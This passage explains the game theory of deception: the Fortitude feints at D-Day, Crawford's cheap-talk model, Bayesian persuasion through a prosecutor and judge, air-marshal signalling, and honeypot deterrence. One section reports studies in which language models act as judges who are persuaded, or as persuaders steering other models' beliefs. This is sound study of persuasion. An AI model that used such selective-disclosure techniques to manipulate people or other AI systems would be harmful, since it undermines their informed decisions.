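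Better observation hurts the attacker from the top of the table to the middle row and helps it below that row. In the last row, if the defender puts a share s where the signal points, an attacker that sends everything to its target gets 1 − s. An attacker that feints with just over half its force has almost half left for the target, meets a defending force of 1 − s there, and gets about 1/2 − (1 − s) = s − 1/2. The two payoffs are equal, at 1/4, when s is 3/4. A convincing feint now takes barely more than half the attacker's force and works every time, whereas it took three quarters with the less sharp revealing signal.

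This is consistent with the result that more information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, because the sharper sensor doesn't provide all the information that the duller one does. A sensor that always names the larger force gives the same reading whether 51% or 100% of the attacker's force is there, so the attacker only has to send just over half its force. With p(x) = x there is no such threshold, and the attacker loses exactly as much as it gains from each bit of force it diverts. The defender would therefore prefer a sensor that measures proportions.

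An attacker can sometimes choose how visible its forces are. Hendricks and McAfee note that stealth bombers are harder to detect than conventional ones, and both are harder to detect than an army on the move. If the defender already has poor information about the attacker's forces, the attacker benefits from making them harder to detect, although Hendricks and McAfee could prove this in general only for a risk-neutral defender. The attacker does better with more visible forces if the defender can already reliably see where the larger force is.

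### How well the feints model fits D-Day

Hendricks and McAfee put the Normandy invasion in the noisy category, where the attacker uses most of its force at the real target and the feint is small. This fits the fact that most of the threat to Calais was imaginary, but other features of the invasion fit less well. In the noisy case, the signal is right more often than not, so a successful feint is the less likely outcome, and the defender only leans towards the place the signal indicates. The Allies also dropped two thirds of their bombs on the place they weren't going to attack, which looks more like the large feints of the revealing case.

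Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, built a different model after raising three objections to this one.

One objection is that an inflatable tank or a false radio message costs very little compared with an invasion, so Fortitude resembles cheap talk more than it resembles a large diversion of force. Hendricks and McAfee can reply that the exercises and the bombing used real resources. The Allies also gave away true information, and Donovan explains that a committee had to decide which facts the double agents could reveal to keep the Germans' trust. But bombing the roads and railways around Calais also made it harder for the German troops there to reach Normandy, so that effort didn't serve the deception alone. Roger Hesketh, one of the officers who ran Fortitude, later found no evidence that the fake radio traffic or the visual displays had contributed anything. That leaves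 the double agents' reports, which were close to cheap talk, as the likely reason the deception worked.

The feints model covers faking that takes little effort only as an extreme case, in the top row of the table, where a negligible feint is enough to blur the signal. The defender then learns nothing and splits its force evenly. Hitler and Field Marshal von Rundstedt, his commander in the west, were instead convinced that the main attack would come at Calais.

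Crawford also objects that the model treats the two places as interchangeable. An undefended Calais would have been the better prize, so if the Allies expected the feint to work, they should have feinted at Normandy and landed at Calais. Hendricks and McAfee reply that an earlier version of their model made Calais the easier target, with no qualitative difference in the results. This is a fair answer to the charge that the model depends on symmetry, but the attacker in that version still chooses its target at random. The model therefore explains why the Allies might have chosen Normandy, but not why they did, and Crawford thinks an explanation of D-Day shouldn't leave that choice to chance. One landing is too little evidence to settle the matter, since the Allies could have landed at Normandy whether they picked it at random or were bound to pick it.

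Crawford's last objection is that D-Day had no precedent, so the two sides would have had to reason their way to equilibrium rather than learn it. He considers this much more fragile, because even people who can follow the reasoning may doubt that their opponents can. Such reasoning is a lot to expect of two general staffs in 1944, especially if the equilibrium involves odds that depend on the details of the signal. Hendricks and McAfee partly answer this objection. In the noisy case, neither side divides its forces at random, and the attacker need not choose its target at random either if it has private views about which battle will be decisive. But the two sides must still hold correct beliefs about each other's plans on the first and only attempt.

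The basic feints model also leaves out the part of Fortitude that came after 6 June, when the Germans could see the landing and had to decide whether another was coming. By about 20 June, von Rundstedt had concluded that Normandy was the main attack and asked for most of the divisions near Calais, but the high command refused. Hendricks and McAfee studied a business version, in which a firm first releases an inferior product, hoping that its rival will spend everything on copying it, and then releases the real one. In equilibrium the rival copies the first product but keeps something in reserve in case it was a decoy. Some reserve at Calais would therefore have been sensible even for a defender who understood the trick, but keeping 19 divisions there for weeks is harder to justify.

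### Lies that cost nothing

Crawford's 2003 model in the *American Economic Review* adds a free message to the guarding game. The attacker announces "Calais" or "Normandy" before the two sides choose where to land and where to defend. An undefended Normandy is worth 1 to the attacker, and an undefended Calais is worth *a*, which is greater than 1. If everyone is rational, the message has no effect and the attacker expects *a*/(1 + *a*), which is 0.58 when *a* is 1.4.

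Crawford then assumes that some players on each side follow simple rules based on level-k thinking, in which a player starts from a naive idea of what the opponent will do and reasons a few steps from there. In experiments on games without messages, players usually start by assuming that the opponent acts at random. When there is a message, Crawford argues, people start from its literal meaning, even if it comes from an enemy.

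A credulous defender guards the place that the attacker names. An attacker who expects this will lie. A defender who expects a lie guards the other place, and an attacker who expects that will tell the truth, as a double bluff. Further rounds of this reasoning only repeat the pattern, so simple attackers are either liars or truth-tellers, and simple defenders are either believers or inverters.

All the simple attackers land at Calais, the more valuable target. A liar says "Normandy" and a double-bluffer says "Calais", but both are confident that the defender will then defend Normandy, so they attack Calais. In Crawford's model, the plainly honest attacker also says "Calais" and lands there.

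The remaining players are fully rational. They don't know which kind of opponent they face, but they know how common each kind is and respond as well as they can. Suppose that a is 1.4, that defenders are 45% believers, 20% inverters and 35% rational, and that attackers are 35% liars, 35% truth-tellers and 30% rational. In the equilibrium, rational defenders guard Calais whatever they hear. A rational attacker has four options.

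| Rational attacker's payoff | Lands at Calais | Lands in Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Calais" | 1.4 × 0.20 = 0.28 | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 |
| Says "Normandy" | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 | 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 |

The attacker does best to say "Calais" and land in Normandy, as the Allies did. This gives it a payoff of 0.80, compared with the 0.58 it could expect if everyone were rational. The lie fools defenders who believe it, and rational defenders are at Calais anyway.

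Crawford asks why the Allies didn't instead announce Normandy and land at Calais. The table shows that this would have won the bigger prize, but only against defenders who believed the announcement, while landing in Normandy wins the smaller prize against rational defenders too.

### Why the rational defender stays at Calais

A rational defender who hears "Calais" knows that the message may be a trick. It could come from a truth-teller (35% of all attackers), who will land at Calais, or from a rational attacker (30%), who will land in Normandy. The chance of a Normandy landing is therefore 0.30/0.65, or 46%. The defender expects to lose 0.46 × 1 = 0.46 if it guards Calais and 0.54 × 1.4 = 0.75 if it guards Normandy, so it stays at Calais despite the risk.

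If it hears "Normandy", the message has come from a liar, who is going to Calais, and the decision is easy.

Three conditions are needed for this equilibrium:

- Believers outnumber inverters. Otherwise the attacker would do better to name the place where it really means to land.
- a × (share of believers) + (share of inverters) is less than 1. This makes Normandy with a false message better for the attacker than Calais with a false message. Here the sum is 0.63 + 0.20 = 0.83.
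- The share of rational attackers is less than a × (share of truth-tellers), so that a defender who hears "Calais" still has more to fear at Calais. Here 0.30 is less than 0.49.

To show how restrictive these conditions are, Crawford gives an example in which a is 1.4, believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars are three times as common as truth-tellers. The equilibrium then requires that believers make up less than 58% of defenders and rational attackers less than 26% of attackers. He considers it plausible that both limits are met. If there are more believers than that, the rational attacker instead feints at Normandy and lands at Calais.

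It's debatable whether the rational defender has been deceived. Before any message, it puts the chance of a landing in Normandy at 30%, because that is the share of attackers who go there. Hearing the false message "Calais" raises this to 46%, which is closer to the truth, whereas hearing the true message "Normandy" would have lowered it to zero. On Sobel's definition, the lie therefore deceives believers but not rational defenders, who are in the wrong place because simple attackers make Calais too dangerous to leave undefended.

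Something similar may have been true of the Germans. Donovan writes that Hitler and von Rundstedt already expected the Allies to choose the shortest crossing, where aircraft based in England could give the most support. The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that writers have exaggerated Fortitude's effect on the German defence and that the invasion could have succeeded without it. In Crawford's model, too, crediting the lie for every defender at Calais would overestimate its effect. With these numbers, 80% of defenders are at Calais when the rational attacker lands, but only the believers, who make up 45% of all defenders, are there because of the message.

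Field Marshal Rommel didn't believe the story and expected a landing in Normandy. He had noticed that Allied fighters sometimes let German reconnaissance aircraft fly over south-eastern England but fiercely drove them away from the south, where the real invasion force was assembling. His request to move three armoured divisions up in support of Normandy failed because Hitler and von Rundstedt disagreed with him. Rommel had evidence about how the Allies were managing what the Germans could see, so he wasn't an inverter in Crawford's sense. A model with a single message and a single defender can't represent that kind of evidence, or a staff that disagrees about it.

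### What the attacker has to know

In Crawford's model, sending a false message doesn't itself lower the attacker's payoff, so the only risk in the deception is misjudging how common each type of defender is. Such a mistake can wipe out the attacker's gain. Suppose it expects 45% believers and 20% inverters, but the true figures are reversed. Saying "Calais" and landing in Normandy then earns 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, slightly less than the 0.58 from the equilibrium in which everyone is rational.

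If inverters had outnumbered believers, the attacker should have told the truth. Saying "Normandy" and landing there would again have earned it 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. Crawford finds an example in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Cao Cao, fleeing after a defeat, can take the easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lies in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. The deceiver again won in the less valuable of two possible ways to win, since both generals would otherwise have preferred the main road. Crawford classifies Kongming as thinking three steps ahead and Cao Cao two.

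An attacker that could recognise its opponent's type would do much better. It would say "Normandy" to a believer and "Calais" to an inverter, then land at Calais and get 1.4 in both cases. Against a rational defender, it would land in Normandy and get 1. With the shares in the example, its average payoff would be 1.4 × 0.65 + 0.35 = 1.26, compared with 0.80 when it knows only the proportions. This assumes that the defenders don't suspect it can do this. If the rational ones did, they would no longer always guard Calais.

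The Allies had some knowledge of this kind. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and at the end of May 1944 they learned that Hitler had told the Japanese ambassador he expected feints, perhaps in Normandy or the Netherlands, followed by the main attack at Calais. He also greatly overestimated the number of divisions in Britain, putting it at more than ninety. The Allies could therefore check, a week before the landing, that Hitler, who made the decisions, believed what they wanted him to believe. A deceiver without such access has to rely on proportions.

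### How rational players protect the others

Simple players do badly in the Fortitude example, and the believers do worst.

| Player | Share of its side | Behaviour | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 30% | Says "Calais", lands in Normandy | 0.80 |
| Liar | 35% | Says "Normandy", lands at Calais | 0.63 |
| Truth-teller | 35% | Says "Calais", lands at Calais | 0.28 |
| Rational defender | 35% | Guards Calais | −0.30 |
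| Inverter | 20% | Guards the place not named | −0.49 |
| Believer | 45% | Guards the place named | −0.79 |

The average attacker gains 0.56 and the average defender loses 0.56, slightly less than the 0.58 in the standard equilibrium, so deception doesn't make attackers as a group better off. It shifts losses onto credulous defenders. The rational defender is often in the wrong place but loses only about half as much as it would if everyone were rational.

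Now suppose 80% of attackers are rational, 10% are liars and 10% are truth-tellers, while 70% of defenders are rational, 20% are believers and 10% are inverters. Rational attackers can no longer all say "Calais" and land in Normandy, because 89% of the attackers who said "Calais" would then be going to Normandy, and rational defenders would defend Normandy.

In the new equilibrium, rational attackers can send each message half the time and land at Calais 27% of the time. The simple attackers all land at Calais, so after either message 5/12 of all attackers land at Calais and 7/12 in Normandy, as in the game without messages. Rational defenders adjust similarly, guarding Normandy 45% of the time when they hear "Calais" and 31% when they hear "Normandy". This offsets the mistakes of believers and inverters, so 5/12 of all defenders guard Normandy after either message.

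A believer who hears "Calais" goes to Calais and loses 1 with probability 7/12, and one who hears "Normandy" goes to Normandy and loses 1.4 with probability 5/12. The believer is as gullible as before, but its expected loss has fallen from 0.79 to 0.58 for either message, the same as everybody else's. The expected payoff of truth-telling attackers rises from 0.28 to 0.58, while that of liars drops slightly from 0.63.

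The rational players act in their own interest, not to protect anyone. If too many defenders went to Normandy after a particular message, rational attackers would send that message and land at Calais, and rational defenders would respond by staying at Calais. The adjustment stops when no rational player can gain by changing strategy.

This works only if enough players are rational. Simple attackers can make up at most 5/12 of attackers (about 42%), because they all go to Calais and a larger share would put too many there. Believers can also make up at most 5/12 of defenders, because they all go to Normandy when they hear "Normandy", and a larger share would put too many there even if every rational defender stayed at Calais. The original example breaks both limits, with 70% simple attackers and 45% believers.

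Crawford suggests that populations may move over time towards a mix that protects simple players. Rational players should become more common as long as they earn more than simple ones, until payoffs are equal and both types can survive together. How far this shift goes depends on whether being rational itself lowers a player's payoff. The shift also takes many encounters, so a defender facing a kind of attack for the first time can't rely on it.

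## The prosecutor and the judge: steering a rational decision with selected information

In Crawford's model of D-Day, lying works because some defenders are not fully rational. But a deceiver can still steer a planner who reasons perfectly, knows exactly how the evidence arises and hears only true reports. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains how with the example of a prosecutor (the deceiver) and a judge (the planner).

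The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

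With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people test positive. After a positive test, the judge correctly puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

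### Why the limit is 60%

Because the judge understands how the evidence was produced, her beliefs after seeing it must average to her prior of 30%. She convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability C, those cases contribute at least 0.5C to the average. The other cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore 0.5C ≤ 0.3, and C is at most 0.6.

To reach this limit, the prosecutor must leave the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits. If she were more than 50% sure when convicting, or had any suspicion left when acquitting, he would win fewer convictions. He must therefore give her some true information, and his test completely clears 40 of the 100 defendants.

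Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the averaging rule is the only restriction. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. The probability of a result in a given state is

(posterior for that state after the result) × (overall probability of the result) ÷ (prior for that state).

For a positive test on an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7.

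The prosecutor can therefore use a graph to choose beliefs directly, without searching through every possible investigation. The horizontal axis is the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 below 50% and 1 at 50% or above. An investigation with two possible results gives two points on this graph. The prosecutor's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior.

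The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the height of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, which looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of it. Here the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50%, then stays flat. Its height at 30% is 0.6. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, he could get 20% convicted, and if 45% were guilty, he could get 90%. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had earlier used this method, called concavification, to study repeated games. The deceiver gains wherever the string is above the graph. If the graph is concave, revealing nothing is best, and if it is convex, revealing everything is best.

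### What the judge loses

The judge is right about all 40 defendants she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, or 70 out of 100. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation has only changed her mistakes, from freeing 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones. A judge who thought wrongful convictions were worse than wrongful acquittals would demand stronger evidence. If she required 90% certainty of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted (0.3/0.9).

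A rational judge can't do worse on average than with no investigation, because she could ignore the results. But she is right 30 percentage points less often than with a complete investigation. So whether the prosecutor has harmed her depends on what investigation, if any, would have happened otherwise.

It's also debatable whether the prosecutor has deceived the judge. He reports every result truthfully, and she correctly believes that half of the people who test positive are guilty. On Sobel's definition, a message can deceive without being a lie, and a positive test on an innocent person leaves the judge further from the truth than a negative one would have. But the prosecutor chose the test, not the result, so "steering" seems a better word than "deceiving".

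If the judge instead doesn't know how the test works and takes a positive result as proof, the prosecutor can use a test that is positive for everybody. The judge then convicts every defendant and is right only 30% of the time. Her false belief about the test raises the conviction rate by 40 percentage points and leaves her worse off than if she had ignored the evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not fully rational. In one of their examples, a lobbyist trying to influence a rational politician does best to fund either a completely revealing study or no study. In practice, industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. This suggests that the intended audience isn't fully rational, that lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or that the model's payoffs are wrong.

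### Why the method fails in a zero-sum game

The prosecutor and the judge both want guilty defendants convicted and disagree only about innocent ones. If their interests were exactly opposed, he would gain nothing. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any fixed action, the planner's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against its belief. The planner picks the best action at each belief, so its payoff follows the highest of these lines, which makes a convex curve.
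2. In a zero-sum game the deceiver's payoff is the negative of the planner's, so its curve is concave.
3. The string stretched over a concave curve lies on the curve everywhere, so no way of revealing information beats revealing none.

This is why messages didn't help the attacker in the guarding game. The attacker's payoff, plotted against the defender's belief, is shaped like a tent with its peak at the prior.

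### Announcing an air marshal

In security, both sides may prefer that no attack takes place, so the conflict is usually not quite zero-sum. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) uses this to improve the protection of passenger flights. Suppose an airline has 20 equally important flights and randomly assigns nine air marshals to them. An attacker who has studied the schedule knows that each flight has a 45% chance of carrying a marshal, but can't tell whether a particular flight has one.

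The attacker gains 1 from attacking an unguarded flight, loses 1 if a marshal is there, and gets 0 by giving up. The airline loses 2 if the attacker strikes an unguarded flight and gains 1 if a marshal catches the attacker. With a 45% chance that a marshal is aboard, the attacker expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks, and the airline's expected payoff is 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65.

Now suppose the captain announces that a marshal is on board on every flight that has one and on 9/11 of the flights that don't. Half of the announcements are then true, so an attacker who hears one has a 50% chance of meeting a marshal and expects to gain nothing by attacking. (If the airline doesn't want to rely on an indifferent attacker giving up, it can make slightly fewer false announcements.) The captain stays silent on only 10% of flights, none of which has a marshal, and the attacker strikes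 those. The airline's expected payoff rises to −0.2.

A tenth marshal would have raised coverage to 50% and deterred every attack, for a payoff of 0. The announcements therefore provide about 70% of the benefit of another marshal. The attacker still expects 0.1, and Xu and colleagues prove that the best signals always leave the attacker exactly as well off as before. Unlike the prosecutor, the captain sometimes lies, but the attacker knows how often and takes this into account, so the lies don't leave the attacker worse off.

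The airline gains because the two sides have different break-even points. The attacker gives up once the chance of a marshal reaches 50%, but the airline prefers no attack until that chance reaches 67%. Between these points both sides prefer no attack, and the announcement raises the attacker's estimate into this range. If the game were zero-sum, with the airline losing only 1 in a successful attack, both break-even points would be 50%, and the airline's expected payoff would be −0.1 with or without announcements.

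Similar reasoning applies to police patrols or inspections if the authority minds a violation more, or values a catch less, than it would in a zero-sum game. In the opposite case, the authority may gain by luring in an attacker who would otherwise stay away, as with honeypots.

### When the deceiver can tamper with the report

Persuasion of this kind depends on commitment. If the prosecutor could see the test result and then report whatever he liked, he would always report a positive one, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everybody. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that assuming commitment is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers have to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. They also prove that a deceiver can never gain more by communicating without commitment than with it. So no way of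 communicating can get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time, provided she understands how it works.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies commitment that sometimes fails. A head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, 0 if it is less than 25% sure, and 1 otherwise. If the bank always publishes the report as designed, the best design for the head of state makes the firm 75% sure of a good economy half the time and 25% sure the other half, for an average investment of 1.5.

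Suppose instead that the leader secretly chooses the message a third of the time. The firm knows this and discounts good news, so the leader has to commission a completely accurate report to get a large investment. Good news then still leaves the firm 75% sure. Average investment falls to 1.33, while the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because it gets better information, even though the bank is less trustworthy. If the leader can interfere any more often, even an accurate report is not convincing enough, and the leader can get an investment of at most 1, the same as with no report.

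In the courtroom, weaker commitment doesn't hurt the prosecutor at first. If he can secretly turn the result positive 20% of the time, he chooses an official test with a false-positive rate of 2/7 instead of 3/7, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. He can keep compensating like this until he is tampering in 3/7 of cases, when the official test has to be perfect; if he tampers more often than that, the judge acquits everybody.

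The airline can tolerate much more disobedience. Captains could ignore the policy up to 82% of the time and announce a marshal whether or not one was aboard, as long as they never announced one falsely the rest of the time. The airline has this much room because the attacker's belief has to rise only from 45% to 50% for it to give up, while the judge's has to rise from 30% to 50%.

### When the judge has other sources

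Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, let the planner buy more information after receiving the deceiver's. They find that the deceiver can always do at least as well by providing enough information that the planner doesn't buy more. Even when the planner doesn't use it, the option to buy more forces the deceiver to be more convincing.

For example, suppose the judge can commission her own inquiry at a price proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. If λ is the price per unit of reduction, their results imply that she convicts without checking only when her belief in guilt is at least 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)). The conviction rate is then 0.3 divided by this threshold. The table shows the price of settling a 50–50 case with certainty, in units where a correct verdict is worth 1, though she can also buy partial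 information for less.

| Price of settling a 50–50 case | Belief needed to convict | Defendants convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiry possible | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 1.39 | 62% | 48% | 82% |
| 0.69 | 73% | 41% | 89% |
| 0.35 | 88% | 34% | 96% |

Matysková and Montes prove that making it easier for the planner to gather its own information never helps the deceiver. When there are only two states and two actions, and the deceiver has something to gain from persuasion, it also never hurts the planner. With more actions, it can hurt the planner. In one of their examples, the planner would take an extreme action if it knew the state, but the deceiver prefers a moderate one, so it keeps the planner somewhat uncertain. As investigating gets easier, the deceiver has to reveal even less, because if it revealed more, the planner would investigate and then take an extreme action.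 This leaves the planner worse off, until investigating becomes so easy that the deceiver gives up and reveals everything.

Information that the judge already has and the prosecutor can't see is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the judge has an informant who is right 80% of the time. If the prosecutor's evidence puts the probability of guilt between 20% and 80%, she convicts only if the informant says the defendant is guilty. At 80% or above, she convicts whatever the informant says.

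The prosecutor's best investigation, found by concavification, leaves this judge 20% sure of guilt five times out of six and 80% sure otherwise, before she takes account of the informant. She convicts 43% of defendants, but she would have convicted 38% on the informant's word alone, so the prosecutor's gain has shrunk from 60 percentage points to about 5. If he could learn what the informant had said before designing his investigation, he could raise the conviction rate to 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time in all three cases.

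### What it is worth to know the judge

The prosecutor may also be unsure how much evidence the judge requires. Suppose half of judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and the other half when it is at least 75%. A prosecutor who knows which kind of judge he faces can get lenient judges to convict 60% of defendants and strict judges to convict 40%, for an average of 50%. If he doesn't know, his best investigation is one that convinces both kinds, and the conviction rate is 40%. If he wrongly assumes that all judges are lenient, the strict ones never convict and the rate drops to 30%.

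So the prosecutor gains 10 points from knowing which judge he faces. When he doesn't know, the lenient judge benefits because she sees evidence strong enough for her strict colleague, and she is right 90% of the time instead of 70%. Kolotilin and colleagues extended the theory to receivers with private information in 2017, and *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) did the same for security games, where the defender can send different signals to different types of attacker.

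The prosecutor's ideal test leaves the judge exactly at the threshold he assumes she has, so if he is slightly wrong and she actually requires 51%, she acquits everyone. He can guard against this by designing a test that leaves her at 52%, which lowers the conviction rate only from 60% to 58%.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences almost always has only a small effect on what the sender can achieve, but they describe an exception. A job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and gets a payoff of 1 from a long-term contract and 0.1 from a short-term one. A recruiter who is sure that she is qualified is indifferent between the two contracts. If he breaks ties in her favour, she can get an expected payoff of 0.5 by revealing whether she is qualified. But if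 he even slightly prefers short-term contracts, he never offers a long-term one, and she gets less than 0.1. She can't protect herself against this as the prosecutor can, because the recruiter is already certain that she is qualified and no evidence could raise his belief further.

The judge may also update her beliefs incorrectly. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) compares a sender who knows the receiver's bias with one who takes the receiver to be perfectly Bayesian, and finds that the receiver may do better with either. Two biased judges illustrate this:

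- A stubborn judge moves only 80% of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. If the prosecutor doesn't realise this, his usual test leaves her at 46% and she acquits everyone, which makes her right 70% of the time. If he knows, he provides stronger evidence. She then convicts 55% of defendants and is right 75% of the time, which is better than an unbiased judge would do.
- An excitable judge counts every piece of evidence twice. With the usual test, she convicts 60% of defendants and is right 70% of the time. A prosecutor who knows her bias uses a weaker test, and she convicts 76% and is right only 54% of the time. She would do better to ignore him.

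A deceiver who knows the planner's bias is therefore more dangerous if the planner overreacts to evidence than if it underreacts. A deceiver who doesn't know the planner can also try to learn from its responses. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) is part of a growing literature on this problem.

### An experiment with commitment

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tested the theory on 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red and two blue balls. A receiver guessed its colour and won $2 for a correct guess, while a sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red.

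The sender first announced a plan, giving the odds of sending the message "red", "blue" or no message for each colour of ball. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the plan. The receiver's message came from the original plan with a known probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revised plan. The sender could lie about the colour in half of the treatments, but could only tell the truth or stay silent in the rest.

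When the sender can fully commit and is allowed to lie, this is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. The sender should say "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, so that the receiver guesses red two thirds of the time. Each participant played 25 rounds with changing partners, and Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten. They measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make.

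| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Lying impossible, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lying impossible, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, more commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. But with full commitment, senders who couldn't lie were more than twice as informative as those who could, although the theory predicts no difference. A planner facing people like these would benefit from accepting only claims it can verify.

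Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. With lying allowed and 80% commitment, about 30% of the strategies amounted to saying "red" whatever the colour, in both the original plan and the revised one. Senders who did this failed to use the advantage that commitment gave them. Another 46% of the strategies were close to the predicted one.

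The receivers weren't perfectly Bayesian either. They guessed red more often as the evidence for it got stronger, but different people switched to red at different strengths of evidence. Against these receivers, the best plan for a sender who could lie was more informative than the theoretical one, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Like a prosecutor who doesn't know which judge he faces, the sender does better by providing more evidence than the average receiver needs.

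### Language models as judges

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) put language models in the place of the judge. They divided trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and presented them to a model in three rounds. The model estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty and decided whether to convict. Some trials began with the evidence most favourable to the prosecution, and others presented the same evidence in reverse order.

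The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B, responded sensibly to the strength of the evidence, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation, while the smaller models' beliefs were noisier. This suggests that a deceiver could use Bayes' rule to roughly predict how a large model will respond. But the simulated prosecutor eventually revealed all the evidence in a fixed order, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deceiver could keep a model's belief just above its threshold for conviction.

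Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to persuade simulated judges. Models trained against judges with various biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian judges, even when the target was GPT-5-mini. This advantage is modest compared with what the prosecutor gains from knowing the judge's threshold.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 shifted the opinions of every language model it tried to persuade, though by widely varying amounts. Larger models' choices about what to disclose also matched the theory more closely. A shift in opinion doesn't necessarily mean the target decided worse, since the judge in the original example changes her verdict in 60% of cases without becoming less accurate.

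*Information Bargaining* (2025) studies persuasion when the receiver can also form its own policy. It tested five language models on persuasion problems with known solutions and kept the two that passed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. With these models, long-term persuasion produced results like those of long-term bargaining. The paper argues that the sender's usual advantage comes partly from proposing first, not only from having private information.

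The judge could take that advantage for herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides can commit, the receiver can threaten to take the sender's least favourite action unless it is certain of the truth. If the judge credibly announces that she will convict only when she is certain of guilt, the prosecutor can do no better than a complete investigation. She then convicts only the guilty 30% of defendants, so she is always right. If she instead announced that she would convict when the probability of guilt was at least 75%, she would be right 90% of the time.

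A human judge may find this promise hard to keep when a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty. The owner of an AI planner could write the threshold into the software and publish it, and the planner would then benefit from being easy to predict. But the available evidence must be able to meet the threshold. If no investigation could establish guilt with more than 90% confidence, a judge who insisted on certainty would acquit everyone and be right only 70% of the time.

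## Honeypots: decoy computers among real ones

A honeypot is a decoy computer or account that a defender places in a network. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. The defender (the deceiver) may want the attacker (the planner) to fear honeypots and give up, or to strike the decoy, which raises an alarm and shows how the attacker works.

### How many honeypots deter an attacker

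Suppose an attacker gains g by breaking into a real machine and loses l by breaking into a honeypot, because the defender then detects the intrusion. If a share h of the machines are honeypots and the attacker can't tell them apart, the attacker's average gain from attacking a random machine is (1 − h)g − hl, which is negative when h exceeds g/(g + l).

With g = 10 and l = 5, the threshold is two thirds. A defender with 20 real servers therefore needs 40 honeypots to make the attacker break even and 41 to make it give up.

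Suppose the attacker can recognise half of all honeypots and never mistakes a real server for one. It ignores the honeypots it recognises, so the defender needs 80 in total to have 40 that go unrecognised. If the attacker recognises a share d of honeypots, the defender needs 40/(1 − d).

The table adds a price of 0.1 per honeypot and assumes the defender loses 10 if the attacker hits a real server. The last column gives the defender's best result if it doesn't try to deter the attack and installs only enough honeypots to make the attacker sometimes miss.

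| Honeypots the attacker recognises | Honeypots needed to deter it | Their cost | Lowest expected loss without deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 80 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 75% | 160 | 16 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 400 | 40 | 10 |

Without honeypots, the defender loses 10. Honeypots cut the loss to 4 if the attacker cannot recognise them. Deterring the attack remains the better policy until the attacker recognises 55% of the honeypots. Above that level, the defender does better to install about 20 and accept the attack. Against an attacker who recognises 90%, the defender should install none.

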